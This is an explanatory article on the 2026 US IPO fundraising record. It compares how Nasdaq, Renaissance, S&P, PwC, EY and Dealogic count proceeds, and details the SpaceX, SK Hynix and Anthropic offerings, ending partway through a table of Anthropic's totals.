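# The 2026 US IPO market and the annual fundraising record

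## What Nasdaq reported in July 2026, and how an IPO raises money

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the general public, after which the shares trade on a stock exchange. The company receives money that it never has to pay back, and the buyers receive part-ownership. Analysts add up the proceeds of a year's IPOs (shares sold times the offer price, before fees) and use the total to gauge how willing investors are to back companies new to the market. The US annual record had stood since 2021.

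In July 2026 Nasdaq, which runs one of the two large American stock exchanges, reported that operating companies had raised $140 billion in US IPOs that year through July 10, almost as much as the $141 billion they raised in all of 2021. An operating company has a business of its own, so these totals exclude investment funds and shell companies. Nasdaq also reported that companies had raised 91% of the 2026 total on its exchange.

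The money had arrived very unevenly. In the first quarter, 26 IPOs raised $9 billion. In the second, 42 IPOs raised $102 billion, of which $75 billion came from a single June offering by SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company. The other 41 raised $27 billion. In July, SK Hynix, a South Korean maker of memory chips, raised $26.5 billion. That leaves about $2.5 billion of the $140 billion for all the other companies that went public in the first ten days of July, though this remainder also includes rounding errors.

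SpaceX alone accounts for more than half of the near-record total. Renaissance Capital, a research firm that keeps its own count, judged in its *2Q 2026 US IPO Market Review* (2026) that the second quarter would have been the biggest since 2021 even without SpaceX. But without SpaceX, no one would have been talking about an annual record in July.

### Who was counting

Nasdaq staff wrote the report in a series based on the IPO Pulse, an index they use to forecast IPO activity. Michael Normyle of Nasdaq told the brokerage Interactive Brokers that they update the index quarterly on the company's Market Makers blog. Nasdaq also earns money from IPOs, because companies pay an exchange to list their shares. It competes for listings with the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), both when companies first go public and afterwards. BNN Bloomberg (2025) reported that 22 companies with a combined market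 value of about $1.2 trillion, including Walmart, moved their listings from the NYSE to Nasdaq in 2025. By November 2026 the contest had "never been so lopsided", according to Reuters' *Anthropic Listing Extends Nasdaq's Dominant Run Against Arch-rival NYSE* (2026), and NYSE executives were under growing pressure to win the next very large IPO.

The 91% figure most deserves scrutiny because it serves as advertising for the exchange. It is Nasdaq's share of the money raised, and two companies dominate that total. If SK Hynix alone had listed on the NYSE, Nasdaq's share would have been about 72%. The exchanges are much closer by number of IPOs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Widens Nasdaq’s 2026 Lead Over NYSE in U.S. Listings* (2026) cites data from the firm Dealogic showing 64 IPOs on Nasdaq and 42 on the NYSE for the year by late November. Nasdaq has not always led in money raised, either. In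 2017 the NYSE took in $28.8 billion from 69 deals, while Nasdaq took in $9.3 billion from 86.

There is less reason to doubt the $140 billion. Axios' *U.S. IPO market poised to break records* (2026) reports a mid-July total of $141.2 billion from Renaissance Capital, which has no exchange to promote. That is within about 1% of the $140 billion and just short of Renaissance's 2021 figure of $142.4 billion. S&P Global (2026) differs more, with only $3.0 billion of IPO proceeds in all of July, a sum that cannot include SK Hynix. The gap comes from how an IPO is defined, which can change the annual total by more than $20 billion.

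### How an IPO works, in one small example

Tarn Meters, an invented company, makes water meters. Its founders, employees and a venture capital fund own all 40 million of its shares. Tarn wants money for a second factory, and the fund, which invested eight years ago, wants some of its money back.

Tarn hires investment banks, called underwriters, to manage and sell the offering. With their help, it files a registration statement, usually Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator. Most of the form is the prospectus, which describes the business, its finances, its risks and how the company plans to use the money. SEC staff read the filing and often ask for changes. They check only the disclosure, and the SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin* warns that they do not judge whether the investment is a good one. When they have no more comments, they declare the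 registration "effective", and the sale can go ahead.

Before that, Tarn announces a price range of $14 to $16 a share. It plans to sell 10 million shares, which would raise $140 million to $160 million. The underwriters then hold a roadshow, where, according to the brokerage Schwab, they market the stock to large investors, answer their questions and gauge demand. The banks record how many shares each client wants, and at what price, in a list called the order book.

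The underwriters then recommend a price based on the order book and their estimates of the company's value, and Tarn makes the final decision. Both want a high price, Tarn because it brings in more money and the banks because their fee is usually a percentage of the deal. But the banks also have to sell every share, and they want repeat business from the buyers, who prefer a lower price. Tarn settles on $15. A company can price above its range if demand is strong enough. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, did so in November, when it marketed its shares at $70 to $78 and priced them at $83, according to Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026). It was selling 980 million shares, so each extra dollar on the price added $980 million to the proceeds.

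Next the underwriters decide who gets the shares, a step called allocation. It matters because a popular IPO has more willing buyers than shares. Most of the stock typically goes to mutual funds, hedge funds, pension funds, insurers and rich individuals. Other people usually have to wait and buy on the exchange, at whatever the price is by then. Some companies reserve a portion for small investors. Anthropic set aside up to 20%, as Revell reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026).

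The 10 million shares in Tarn's offering come from two places. Tarn creates 8 million new ones, and the venture fund sells 2 million that it already owns. A buyer can't tell them apart, but the money goes to different people:

| Part of the offering | Shares | Proceeds at $15 | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| New shares | 8 million | $120 million | Tarn |
| The fund's existing shares | 2 million | $30 million | The venture fund |
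| Base deal | 10 million | $150 million | Both |
| Over-allotment option, if the banks use all of it | 1.5 million | $22.5 million | Tarn |
| Deal including the option | 11.5 million | $172.5 million | Both |

A newspaper would report that Tarn "raised $150 million", but the company gets $120 million, less fees. According to the SEC's bulletin, most large IPOs consist only of new shares. A tally of proceeds normally includes both new shares and those sold by existing holders, so it can overstate how much companies had to spend. The difference was small for Anthropic, where existing holders supplied about 24 million of the 980 million shares.

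The over-allotment option, also called the greenshoe, gives the underwriters the right to buy extra shares at the offer price, usually up to 15% of the deal, within about 30 days of pricing. Tarn's banks allot 11.5 million shares to their clients, although the base deal contains only 10 million, so they owe 1.5 million shares that they don't yet have. If the stock climbs to $18, buying those shares on the exchange would cost the banks $3 a share more than their clients paid, so they use the option and Tarn sells them another 1.5 million new shares. If the stock slips to $13, the banks buy the missing shares on the exchange, which helps hold up the price. They let the option lapse, and Tarn's deal stays at $150 million.

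The size of an IPO can therefore change weeks after the first reports. SpaceX's base deal was $75 billion, but an EconoTimes headline put the completed deal at $86.25 billion, exactly 15% more. Nasdaq evidently used the base deal, since subtracting $75 billion from $102 billion gives the $27 billion it reported for everyone else in the quarter. With the other $11.25 billion included, the 2026 total was already past $141 billion on July 10, but a fair comparison with 2021 would have to include the option for that year too.

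When Tarn's shares start trading, normally only the 10 million from the offering can be bought and sold. The founders, the employees and the fund hold the other 38 million and have signed a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set time, typically 180 days. Bankers and regulators call these locked-up shares the overhang. With so few shares available at first, a burst of demand can push the price up steeply. When the lock-up ends, a wave of sales can push it down again.

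If Tarn closes its first day at $18, its first-day return, measured from the $15 offer price, is 20%. Tarn receives none of that gain because it sold its shares at $15, so the proceeds counted toward the fundraising record do not change. Proceeds also differ from the value of the whole company. After the base deal, Tarn has 48 million shares, worth $720 million at the offer price, and it has sold about a fifth of them. SpaceX had a market value of $1.7 trillion at listing, according to Renaissance Capital, and raised $75 billion by selling a small fraction of the company.

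### Offerings that resemble an IPO

Tarn is an easy case because it is an American company with a real business, and its shares have never traded before. Many offerings lack one of these features, and whoever keeps the tally has to decide whether to count them.

A special purpose acquisition company, or SPAC, is a shell company with no product or customers. It raises money in an IPO to buy a private company later, and that company then becomes public without holding its own IPO. Legally, the SPAC's share sale is an IPO like any other. Nasdaq's $140 billion and $141 billion figures exclude SPACs because they cover only operating companies, so totals for other years are comparable only if they also exclude SPACs.

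Foreign companies raise a different problem, because some of their US listings are not initial offerings. Many of these companies list through American depositary receipts (ADRs), US-traded securities that represent shares of a foreign company. A bank holds the underlying shares and issues the receipts, which investors can trade in dollars on a US exchange. Selling ADRs can be a true IPO if the company has never been public. If it already trades at home, the sale is a cross-listing, meaning a listing on a second exchange. SK Hynix had traded in Seoul for decades. Axios called its July offering a cross-listing but reported a Renaissance total that included it, and Nasdaq counted it too. The argument for counting it is that American investors put $26.5 billion of new money into a stock that was new to their exchanges. The argument against is that the company was already public, so the offering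 was not initial. Without SK Hynix, Nasdaq's total on July 10 would have been about $113.5 billion, far short of the record.

A follow-on offering is a sale of shares by a company that is already public on the same market, and it doesn't count as an IPO, however large it is. Alphabet, the parent of Google, set out in 2026 to raise $84.75 billion through such an offering to pay for its AI plans, according to a Reuters headline cited in Interactive Brokers' *The New-Issue Window Flies Open* (2026). That is more than the base deal of either SpaceX or Anthropic. The IPO record is therefore smaller than the total that American stock investors gave to companies in 2026.

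### After July

Fundraising broke the annual record soon after Nasdaq's report. The autumn was slow. *Nasdaq CEO flags ‘modest softening’ in IPO market* (Biswas, 2026) describes how rising interest rates and an energy shock led companies such as Oura, which makes wearable health devices, to postpone their offerings. In November, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion and listed on Nasdaq, taking the year's total above $220 billion by Dealogic's count.

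Whether 2026 holds the record in dollars is thus no longer in much doubt. What the record is worth as evidence about the market depends on several further questions, and they are best taken in this order, because the later answers rest on the earlier ones:

1. Which offerings count as IPOs, and what does the year add up to under each definition?
2. How did SpaceX, SK Hynix and Anthropic raise such sums, and who received the money?
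3. How much of the total is left without the few largest offerings?
4. How much of it went to companies that depend on artificial intelligence, and how strict should the test for that be?
5. Does 2026 still stand above 2021, and above the dot-com peak of 1999–2000, after allowing for inflation, the size of the stock market and the number of companies?
6. Could a company with no link to AI and no famous name go public on reasonable terms?
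7. Did the people who bought the new shares make money?

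## Deciding what counts as an IPO and adding up the year

Published totals of US IPO proceeds for the first half of 2026 range from $111 billion to $153.3 billion. The $42 billion gap is almost as much as IPOs raised in all of 2025. It comes from different definitions, not counting errors. The organisations that publish the totals set different minimum offering sizes and disagree about whether to include SPACs, the shares that underwriters buy under an over-allotment option, and foreign companies that already trade at home. SPACs and over-allotment shares explain nearly all of the gap. SK Hynix sold its shares in July, so it doesn't affect the first-half totals, but the annual record fell in either July or November, depending on whether SK Hynix is counted.

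### SPACs

The main reason to leave SPACs out of the IPO total is that they raise money before they have a business to spend it on. Shareholders can also redeem their shares, taking their money back, when a SPAC proposes a merger. In EY's *Why IPO markets are gaining momentum now* (2026), Mark Schwartz, who advises on IPOs and SPACs at the accounting firm, named high redemptions among the problems of the last SPAC cycle. Many SPACs also take a long time to find a company to buy, and some never do. In 2025, 138 SPACs raised $25.8 billion, while only 42 companies completed a merger with one, according to Renaissance Capital's *US IPO Market 2025 Annual Review* (2025).

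Besides their legal status as IPOs, the argument for counting SPACs is that a total without them leaves out every company that goes public by merging with one. The bank Mizuho (2022) counted 204 such mergers in 2021, worth more than $460 billion.

SPACs make up most US IPOs but raise a modest share of the money. S&P Global (2026) counted 118 SPACs among the 192 IPOs in the first half. That share, 61.5%, was the highest for any first half in at least 25 years, just above the 60.8% in 2021. The 118 SPACs raised $23.4 billion, or 15% of the proceeds, whereas in 2021 SPACs raised more than half of the year's money. Including SPACs therefore adds far more to the 2021 total than to the 2026 total, and it is the only choice about what to count that can still deny 2026 the record.

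The totals without SPACs are a better measure of whether businesses could raise money from the public, because a SPAC's proceeds may reach a business years later or not at all.

### Over-allotment shares

The accounting firm PwC leaves out over-allotment shares in its *Global IPO Watch H1 2026* (2026), while S&P Global includes them. PwC takes its data from S&P's database, so the two sets of figures are easy to compare. PwC reports that Cerebras Systems, a maker of AI chips, raised $5.55 billion and that the industrial company Innio raised $2.43 billion. S&P Global puts the amounts at $6.4 billion and $2.8 billion. Both of S&P's figures are 15% higher, which matches a fully used over-allotment option. Its figure for SpaceX is also 15% higher, at $86.2 billion instead of $75 billion.

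Over-allotment shares raise money, which is a good reason to count them. But banks use the option when a stock rises, so a total that includes these shares will be slightly higher in years when new stocks do well.

Such a total can also change later. *Why the 2026 IPO boom is about to broaden beyond AI mega-deals* (Estrada, 2026) reported EY's first-half US figure as about $115.6 billion on July 11. EY has since put it at $128 billion. SpaceX's over-allotment shares would account for about $11.2 billion of the $12.4 billion difference.

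Counting only base deals avoids such revisions. Renaissance Capital's *Fall 2026 US IPO Preview* (2026), published on September 8, puts the year's proceeds at $146 billion, or $71 billion without SpaceX, so Renaissance was still counting SpaceX at $75 billion almost three months after the offering.

Either method works for comparing one year with another as long as both years follow it.

### Whether SK Hynix held an IPO

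SK Hynix sold 177.9 million American depositary receipts at $149 each, which comes to $26.5 billion. Its ordinary shares already traded in Seoul.

In an ordinary IPO, the banks have to price shares that have never traded publicly. SK Hynix's shares already traded in Seoul, so the banks could work from the market price, and investors could review the company's many years of trading history. In both respects, the sale was closer to a follow-on offering than to SpaceX's IPO in June. If an IPO is a company's first sale of shares to the general public, SK Hynix's 2026 sale does not count as one.

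A measure of American demand for newly listed stocks can still include the money. Estrada compromised by ranking the offering among the largest US share sales by a foreign issuer without calling it an IPO.

Nasdaq's economists and Renaissance count SK Hynix as an IPO, while S&P Global does not, and Dealogic's November total suggests that it doesn't either. Renaissance's choice is a little odd, because it tracks new filings only from companies that "lack significant public trading", and SK Hynix fits that description only if its trading in Seoul is ignored.

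### Small companies, funds and other borderline cases

Renaissance Capital excludes companies with a market value below $50 million, and PwC's global report excludes offerings that raise less than $5 million. These minimums hardly affect the total raised. Of the 202 IPOs that Renaissance counted in 2025, 131 raised less than $100 million, and the median IPO that year raised only $15 million. If each of those 131 companies had raised the median amount, they would have brought in about $2 billion of the year's $44 billion.

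The choice of minimum offering size can reverse the trend in the number of IPOs. S&P Global found that IPOs by companies other than SPACs fell from 102 in the first half of 2025 to 74 in the first half of 2026. PwC's US team found that they nearly doubled, from 34 to 65, according to the trade publication CFO Dive (2026). The most likely explanation is that PwC's US team leaves out very small offerings, which were common in 2025 and scarcer in 2026. With SPACs included, S&P's count rose from 168 to 192. Each comparison is correct under its own definition, so a writer can pick whichever suits the argument.

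A low floor suits studies of whether small businesses can go public at all, but it also lets in many tiny foreign issuers. Foreign companies accounted for 115 of the 202 IPOs Renaissance counted in 2025, and most of them were very small. The median IPO of 2021 raised $176 million, almost twelve times as much as the median of 2025, so the same floor excludes a very different share of IPOs in different years.

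The published rules of Renaissance, PwC and S&P all exclude closed-end funds, which sell a fixed number of shares to the public and invest the money in securities. Such a sale is legally an IPO, but the money goes into a portfolio instead of a business. PwC also excludes business development companies, which are funds that mostly lend to smaller firms.

Some companies are hard to classify as either a fund or an operating company. Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust, a real estate company, raised about $1.75 billion in May and ended its first day of trading with a market value of about $1.7 billion, by PwC's figures. Nearly all of its value was the cash it had just raised. PwC counts it as an IPO. Nasdaq's economists may have treated it as a fund. That is a guess, but it would explain about half of the $3.7 billion by which their first-half total falls short of Renaissance's.

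The totals also exclude private share sales, even those made alongside an IPO. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic sold $26 billion of shares privately to seven technology companies at the same time as its public offering. None of that money is in the $81.3 billion. Renaissance does count direct listings, in which a company's existing shares start trading on an exchange. These add to its number of IPOs but normally raise no money.

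A US total covers offerings on US exchanges, regardless of the company's home country. It therefore includes Innio, which is German, and Bending Spoons, an Italian software company that raised $1.7 billion at the end of June. When a company holds an IPO in two countries at once, PwC credits the full sum to both, so adding up PwC's national totals counts some money twice.

### Why the first-half totals differ

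Not every organisation publishes its rules, but they can usually be inferred from its figures. The SEC (2026) announced in September that 208 IPOs had raised over $137 billion in the first half. Its IPO count must include SPACs, because S&P found only 74 IPOs without them. The SEC must also have counted SpaceX at about $75 billion, because a figure of $86.2 billion would leave only $51 billion for all other IPOs, and the other counts that include SPACs have at least $59 billion. Stout (2026), a financial advisory firm, reported 186 IPOs and $134.2 billion, with SpaceX at $75 billion. Its IPO count is also too high to exclude SPACs.

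Excluding SK Hynix from Renaissance's mid-July figure of $141.2 billion gives a first-half total of $114.7 billion. Most of that came in the second quarter, when Renaissance Capital (2026) counted 48 IPOs that raised $104.8 billion. Both numbers are slightly higher than those of Nasdaq's economists.

| Source | First-half total | SPACs | Over-allotment shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq's economists | $111 billion | Out | Out |
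| Renaissance Capital | $114.7 billion | Out | Out |
| EY | $128 billion | Out | In |
| Stout | $134.2 billion | In | Out |
| PwC | $135.3 billion | In | Out |
| SEC | Over $137 billion | In | Out |
| S&P Global | $153.3 billion | In | In |

Totals based on the same two answers are within $4 billion of each other. PwC also publishes its SPAC total, $20.5 billion. Subtracting that from PwC's figure leaves $114.8 billion, almost the same as Renaissance's.

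The highest total in the table can be turned into Renaissance's in three steps:

| Step | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| S&P Global's total | | $153.3 billion |
| Remove the 118 SPACs | −$23.4 billion | $129.9 billion |
| Put SpaceX at its base deal | −$11.2 billion | $118.7 billion |
| Put the other operating companies at their base deals | −$3.9 billion | $114.8 billion |
| Renaissance's total, for comparison | | $114.7 billion |

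Without SPACs, S&P's total is close to EY's $128 billion, as expected, because both count over-allotment shares. After the SpaceX adjustment, it is still $4 billion above Renaissance's total. The last step uses PwC's data to remove the over-allotment shares of operating companies other than SpaceX. S&P reports that these companies raised $43.7 billion, while PwC, which uses the same database but excludes over-allotment shares, reports $39.8 billion. The result is within $0.1 billion of Renaissance's total, partly by luck, because the firms don't include exactly the same small offerings.

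Nasdaq has also published a figure of $129.3 billion, but it covers only offerings on Nasdaq's own exchange, so it is not comparable with these totals. It is higher than the $111 billion that Nasdaq's economists reported for both exchanges in the first half, so it presumably uses a wider definition. Nasdaq's release for an earlier year, *Leading U.S. exchange by number of IPOs and proceeds raised* (2021), included SPACs that had raised $92 billion, which suggests that the new figure includes them too. With SPACs and SpaceX's over-allotment shares included, $129.3 billion for one exchange is plausible. Subtracting it from S&P's total would leave $24 billion for the NYSE.

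### The 2021 total on the same rules

The old record, set in 2021, also depends on the counting rules. Renaissance Capital (2022) counted $142.4 billion from 397 IPOs, close to Nasdaq's $141 billion. But in December 2021 EY (2021) expected the year to end with $155.7 billion from 416 IPOs, and Refinitiv (2021) reported $154 billion from just under 400. None of these figures includes SPACs.

The extra $12 billion or $13 billion in EY's 2021 total probably comes from over-allotment shares, because the numbers of IPOs are too similar for a few more small companies to account for it. In the first half of 2026, over-allotment shares added about 10% to what operating companies other than SpaceX raised. Adding 10% to Renaissance's 2021 total gives about $156 billion, almost exactly EY's figure. This is an inference from the size of the gap. If a 2026 total includes over-allotment shares, it therefore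 has to exceed about $155 billion to set a record. Nasdaq's $141 billion is about $14 billion too low to compare with EY's 2026 figures.

Including SPACs changes the 2021 total far more. Mizuho counted 612 SPACs, which raised over $160 billion and made up about 52% of IPO proceeds, implying a total of about $308 billion. Refinitiv's figures imply a total of more than $308 billion, since it reported that SPACs had raised more than the $154 billion from traditional IPOs. Adding Mizuho's SPAC figure to Renaissance's $142.4 billion gives about $302 billion, and adding it to EY's estimate gives about $316 billion.

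Other counts of SPACs support a sum of this size. S&P Global's *Equities Update* (2021) reports that 467 SPACs had raised $133 billion by early October 2021. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Backed by SPACs, IPOs Hit New Heights in 2021* (2022) counts 681 SPACs raising $172.3 billion worldwide, which leaves about $12 billion for SPACs outside the United States. With SPACs included, the record 2026 has to beat is between $300 billion and $316 billion, more than twice the record reported in July.

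### The total by December

The most recent full count dates from November 19, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. EconoTimes, citing a Reuters analysis of Dealogic data, reported $201.8 billion raised on Nasdaq and $20.8 billion on the NYSE, for a total of $222.6 billion from 106 IPOs. The count must exclude SPACs, because more than 106 of them went public in the first half alone. The total does include over-allotment shares, judging by Dealogic's figure for SpaceX. *AI drives global ECM surge in 1H26* (2026), a release from Dealogic's parent company, ION Analytics, records that IPO at $86.2 billion, which includes them.

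Dealogic's total of $222.6 billion as of November 19 is too small to include SK Hynix, so Dealogic does not count it as an IPO. EY's first-half total, which comes from Dealogic data, is $128 billion. Adding Anthropic's $81.3 billion brings it to $209.3 billion. Adding SK Hynix would bring it to $235.8 billion, $13 billion more than Dealogic reported, even before including any other company that went public between July and November. Counting only SpaceX's base deal would lower the sum to about $224.6 billion, which is still too high. EY may filter the data before adding them up, but then Dealogic's own first-half total would be higher and the mismatch larger. With SK Hynix, Dealogic's November 19 total would have been $249.1 billion.

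Renaissance counts IPOs differently but reaches a similar answer. Adding Anthropic's base deal to its September 8 total of $146 billion gives $227.3 billion, which is a minimum because it excludes what other companies raised in the autumn. Renaissance had forecast $275 billion for the full year. Reaching that would take another $48 billion, and the most likely source was OpenAI, which by July was reportedly considering a 2027 IPO instead.

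The total is unlikely to have grown much since November 19. Bank of America chief executive Brian Moynihan said that month that some smaller companies were moving their offerings into early 2027 to give investors time to absorb Anthropic's, according to EconoTimes. The largest possible addition is from Anthropic's over-allotment option, which gives its underwriters 30 days to buy up to 147 million more shares at $83, for another $12.2 billion. The stock opened at $111.50, and the banks have a strong incentive to use the option as long as it stays above $83. If they use all of it, Dealogic's total would rise to about $234.8 billion without any new IPO.

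### When the record fell

By Renaissance's count, 2026 was $1.2 billion short of the annual record on July 13. Csquare, a data center operator, planned to raise up to $1.35 billion on July 15, enough to break the record, and Axios reported that it would be broken that week. But Csquare had to price its shares below its announced range and raised $1.2 billion, according to S&P Global (2026). That would have brought Renaissance's total to $142.4 billion, level with 2021. Standard Nuclear planned to price its shares the same day and was seeking up to $384 million, and even a small part of that would have broken the tie. If both offerings went ahead on schedule, the record was broken on July 15. The sandwich chain Jersey Mike's raised another $1.0 billion before the end of the month, so the total passed the record by then in any case. The count by Nasdaq's economists was about $1 billion short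 of the record on July 10, so the same offerings would have carried it past 2021 as well.

Counting over-allotment shares barely changes the date the record is broken, because the 2021 total to beat then becomes $155.7 billion, by EY's count. EY's total for the first half of 2026 plus the SK Hynix offering is $154.5 billion, again $1.2 billion short.

The date the record fell depends heavily on whether SK Hynix is counted. Without it, Renaissance's total on September 8 would have been $119.5 billion, still $23 billion below the record. By Dealogic's count, the other autumn IPOs did not close the gap. Its total was about $141.3 billion just before Anthropic priced its shares, compared with a record of about $155 billion under its rules. (That total is close to Nasdaq's $141 billion only by coincidence, so the two are easy to confuse.) On this reading, the record lasted until November, when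 Anthropic's IPO alone pushed the total past it.

| What the total includes | 2021 | 2026 through November 19 | When 2026 passed 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base deals, with SK Hynix | $142.4 billion | At least $227.3 billion | Mid-July |
| Base deals, without SK Hynix | $142.4 billion | At least $200.8 billion | November |
| Over-allotment shares, with SK Hynix | About $155 billion | $249.1 billion | Second half of July |
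| Over-allotment shares, without SK Hynix | About $155 billion | $222.6 billion | November |
| Over-allotment shares and SPACs, with SK Hynix | $300–316 billion | $272.5 billion, plus SPACs since June | Not on these figures |

The last row adds the first half's $23.4 billion of SPACs to Dealogic's total and SK Hynix. If the banks use all of Anthropic's over-allotment option, the sum would rise to $284.7 billion. SPACs that went public after June should also be counted. At the first half's pace, they would add another $23.4 billion by the end of December, bringing the total to about $308 billion, the same as Mizuho's figures imply for 2021. So with SPACs included, 2026 can at best roughly match 2021, and only if SK Hynix is counted, the banks use all of Anthropic's option and SPACs have a strong second half. Without SK Hynix, 2026 would end almost $20 billion below even the lowest estimate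 for 2021.

Final counts are usually published around the turn of the year. Renaissance published its 2025 review on December 18 and an updated review of 2021 on January 3, 2022. Anthropic's underwriters have until about December 18 to use their option, so a year-end total published before then may still need to change by as much as $12.2 billion under Dealogic's rules, but not under Renaissance's.

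## How SpaceX, SK Hynix and Anthropic raised their money

On November 20, the day after the stock began trading, Anthropic (2026) announced that its underwriters had exercised their full option, buying another 147 million shares at $83 each. This increased the offering from $81.3 billion to $93.5 billion. Dealogic's total for the year therefore rises to about $234.8 billion.

Three offerings in 2026 were megadeals, defined here as offerings that raised at least $10 billion: SpaceX's in June, SK Hynix's in July and Anthropic's in November. News reports give different figures for these deals. For Anthropic's IPO, they give $79.4 billion, $81.3 billion, $91.6 billion or $93.5 billion. All four figures are correct, but they cover different sets of shares.

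### Where to find the terms

The best source for an offering's terms is the prospectus, but a company files several versions. According to orthogonal.info's blog post *The SpaceX 424B Prospectus Is Free on SEC EDGAR*, the S-1 leaves the final terms blank. After pricing, the company files a final prospectus, labelled 424B4, with the price, number of shares and underwriters' fee. SpaceX filed its S-1 on May 20 and amended it on June 1 and again on June 3, eight days before pricing.

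The cover of a prospectus lists the price, the number of shares for sale, who is selling them and the size of the over-allotment option. A summary inside, headed "The Offering", gives the total number of shares that will exist after the sale. Multiplying that total by the offer price gives the value of the company, and dividing the number of shares sold by it gives the fraction of the company that the buyers received.

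| | SpaceX | SK Hynix | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $135 | $149 per ADR | $83 |
| Sold in the base deal | 555.6 million shares | 177.9 million ADRs | 980 million shares |
| Seller | SpaceX | SK Hynix | Anthropic (97.6%) and existing holders (2.4%) |
| Base deal | $75.0 billion | $26.5 billion | $81.3 billion |
| Over-allotment option | 83.3 million shares, all used | None in the reported total | 147 million shares, all used |
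| Completed deal | $86.25 billion | $26.5 billion | $93.5 billion |
| Company value at the offer price | $1.77 trillion | $1.09 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| Fraction of the company sold, with the option | 4.9% | 2.4% | About 6.2% |

Tarn Meters, the invented company, sold about a fifth of itself. SpaceX, SK Hynix and Anthropic each sold a much smaller stake, but they raised huge sums because the companies were so large. Selling a fifth of SpaceX at $135 a share would have meant raising about $350 billion.

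### SpaceX's fixed price

The cover of SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated June 3, lists 555,555,555 Class A shares at an expected price of $135. The share count is $75 billion divided by $135, so SpaceX apparently decided how much to raise first and calculated the number of shares from that. SpaceX was the only seller in the IPO, so all the money, less fees, went to the company and none went to early investors or employees.

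SpaceX announced a single price of $135 instead of a price range, and kept it. *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026), the press release of June 11, gives the same figure. Renaissance Capital (2026) took the single price and the short roadshow as a possible sign that SpaceX had already lined up large commitments from investors. That is plausible, because a company that names one price in public can't lower it without admitting that demand was weak, so it has good reason to sound out the biggest buyers first. The drawback of a single price is that strong demand doesn't automatically raise it, whereas strong demand did raise Anthropic's price.

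SpaceX left itself some room to charge more than $135 a share. Its *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026), a separate document for small investors in Europe, has a maximum price of $162, which is 20% higher. At $162, the same number of shares would have raised $90 billion.

After the base deal, SpaceX had 7.38 billion Class A shares and 5.70 billion Class B shares. At $135 each, they were worth $1.77 trillion, the value Fortune (2026) reported. Renaissance's figure was lower, at $1.7 trillion, because it left out 1.3 billion restricted Class B shares, which Musk keeps only if SpaceX meets performance and other conditions. But it also added shares that SpaceX may have to issue later, for example to employees with stock options, which is called a "fully diluted" count. The choice of count hardly affects the fraction of SpaceX sold in the base deal, which was 4.2% on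 the prospectus count and about 4.4% on Renaissance's.

The buyers' share of the votes is much smaller than their share of the company. A Class A share has one vote and a Class B share has ten, so the 638.9 million shares sold in the completed deal carry only about 1% of the votes. Musk, who owns most of the Class B shares, has about 82%.

### Why SpaceX has two completed totals

Some sources say SpaceX raised $86.25 billion, and others say $85.7 billion. The larger figure is what investors paid for the 638,888,888 shares SpaceX sold at $135 each, including those sold under the option.

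The smaller number, $85.7 billion, is what SpaceX had left after costs. The company's own announcement, *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026), misleadingly calls it "gross proceeds", which should mean the sum before costs. But Quartr's *Space Exploration Technologies (SPCX) Registration filing summary* gives SpaceX's expected net proceeds as $74.4 billion, or $85.7 billion if the underwriters used their full option. SiliconANGLE (2026) also described the $85.7 billion as net when SpaceX published its quarterly results in August.

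The underwriters' fee explains nearly all of the difference. It was $500 million, according to a headline on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn that appears below 杨's *SpaceX收涨20%！IPO募资总额升至857亿美元，“绿鞋”超额配售落定*. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley each took $100 million of it. The fee was 90 cents a share in the base deal, or about 0.7% of the money raised. Legal, accounting and other expenses would make up the rest.

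The banks charged SpaceX no fee for selling the over-allotment shares, so the option raised the expected net proceeds by about $11.3 billion, the same as its gross value apart from rounding. SpaceX disclosed this unusual arrangement in a footnote on the cover of the prospectus.

For comparisons with other completed deals, the right figure is $86.25 billion.

### SK Hynix's receipts and its Korean shares

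Renaissance Capital (2026) put SK Hynix's market value at $1.09 trillion, so the $26.5 billion offering came to about 2.4% of the company.

A company chooses the ratio of ADRs to shares, and for SK Hynix it appears to be ten ADRs to one share. Dividing the whole company's market value by $149 gives about 7.29 billion ADRs, and SK Hynix has only about 730 million ordinary shares. On that ratio, the offering represented about 17.8 million Korean shares worth $1,490 each. The smaller unit lets someone with a few hundred dollars invest, though it makes no difference to a large fund.

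The ratio also links the ADR price to the Seoul share price. If ten ADRs cost much more in New York than one share costs in Seoul, a trader can profit by buying the share, exchanging it for ADRs and selling them, as long as the rules allow the exchange. The banks used the Seoul price as a guide and set the final ADR price at the midpoint of the proposed terms.

It is less clear whether SK Hynix's banks had an over-allotment option. If they did, the published total does not show it. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), an Associated Press story from four months later, still gives $26.5 billion.

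SK Hynix could have sold new shares in Seoul, where its shares already traded. New York's main advantage was probably access to more buyers. An American who wants the Korean shares needs won and a broker with access to the Korean exchange, and some funds may hold only US-listed securities. Reaching these investors helps when a company is selling $26.5 billion of stock.

The timing was favourable too. Renaissance noted that memory stocks had surged in 2026 and that the industry is cyclical, with results that swing from quarter to quarter. Selling shares near the top of the cycle lets a company raise money by selling a smaller stake. At half the share price, SK Hynix would have had to sell nearly 5% of the company to raise the same sum.

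### How Anthropic's offering grew

Anthropic used a price range, and its offering grew in value by a third before the sale. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, reported that the company first planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78, which would have raised about $61 billion at the midpoint. Anthropic then added 155 million shares and priced the whole offering at $83 per share. The extra shares, valued at the $74 midpoint, added about $11.5 billion, and the higher price added another $8.8 billion.

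According to EconoTimes' account of the prospectus, Anthropic received $78.84 billion and existing shareholders received $1.95 billion after the underwriters' fee. The fee on the base deal was therefore about $550 million, roughly the same percentage that SpaceX paid.

News reports give different totals depending on whether they count the existing holders' shares, the option and a private sale that took place at the same time.

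| Sum | What it includes |
|---|---|
| $78.8 billion | Anthropic's own shares in the base deal, after the underwriters' fee |
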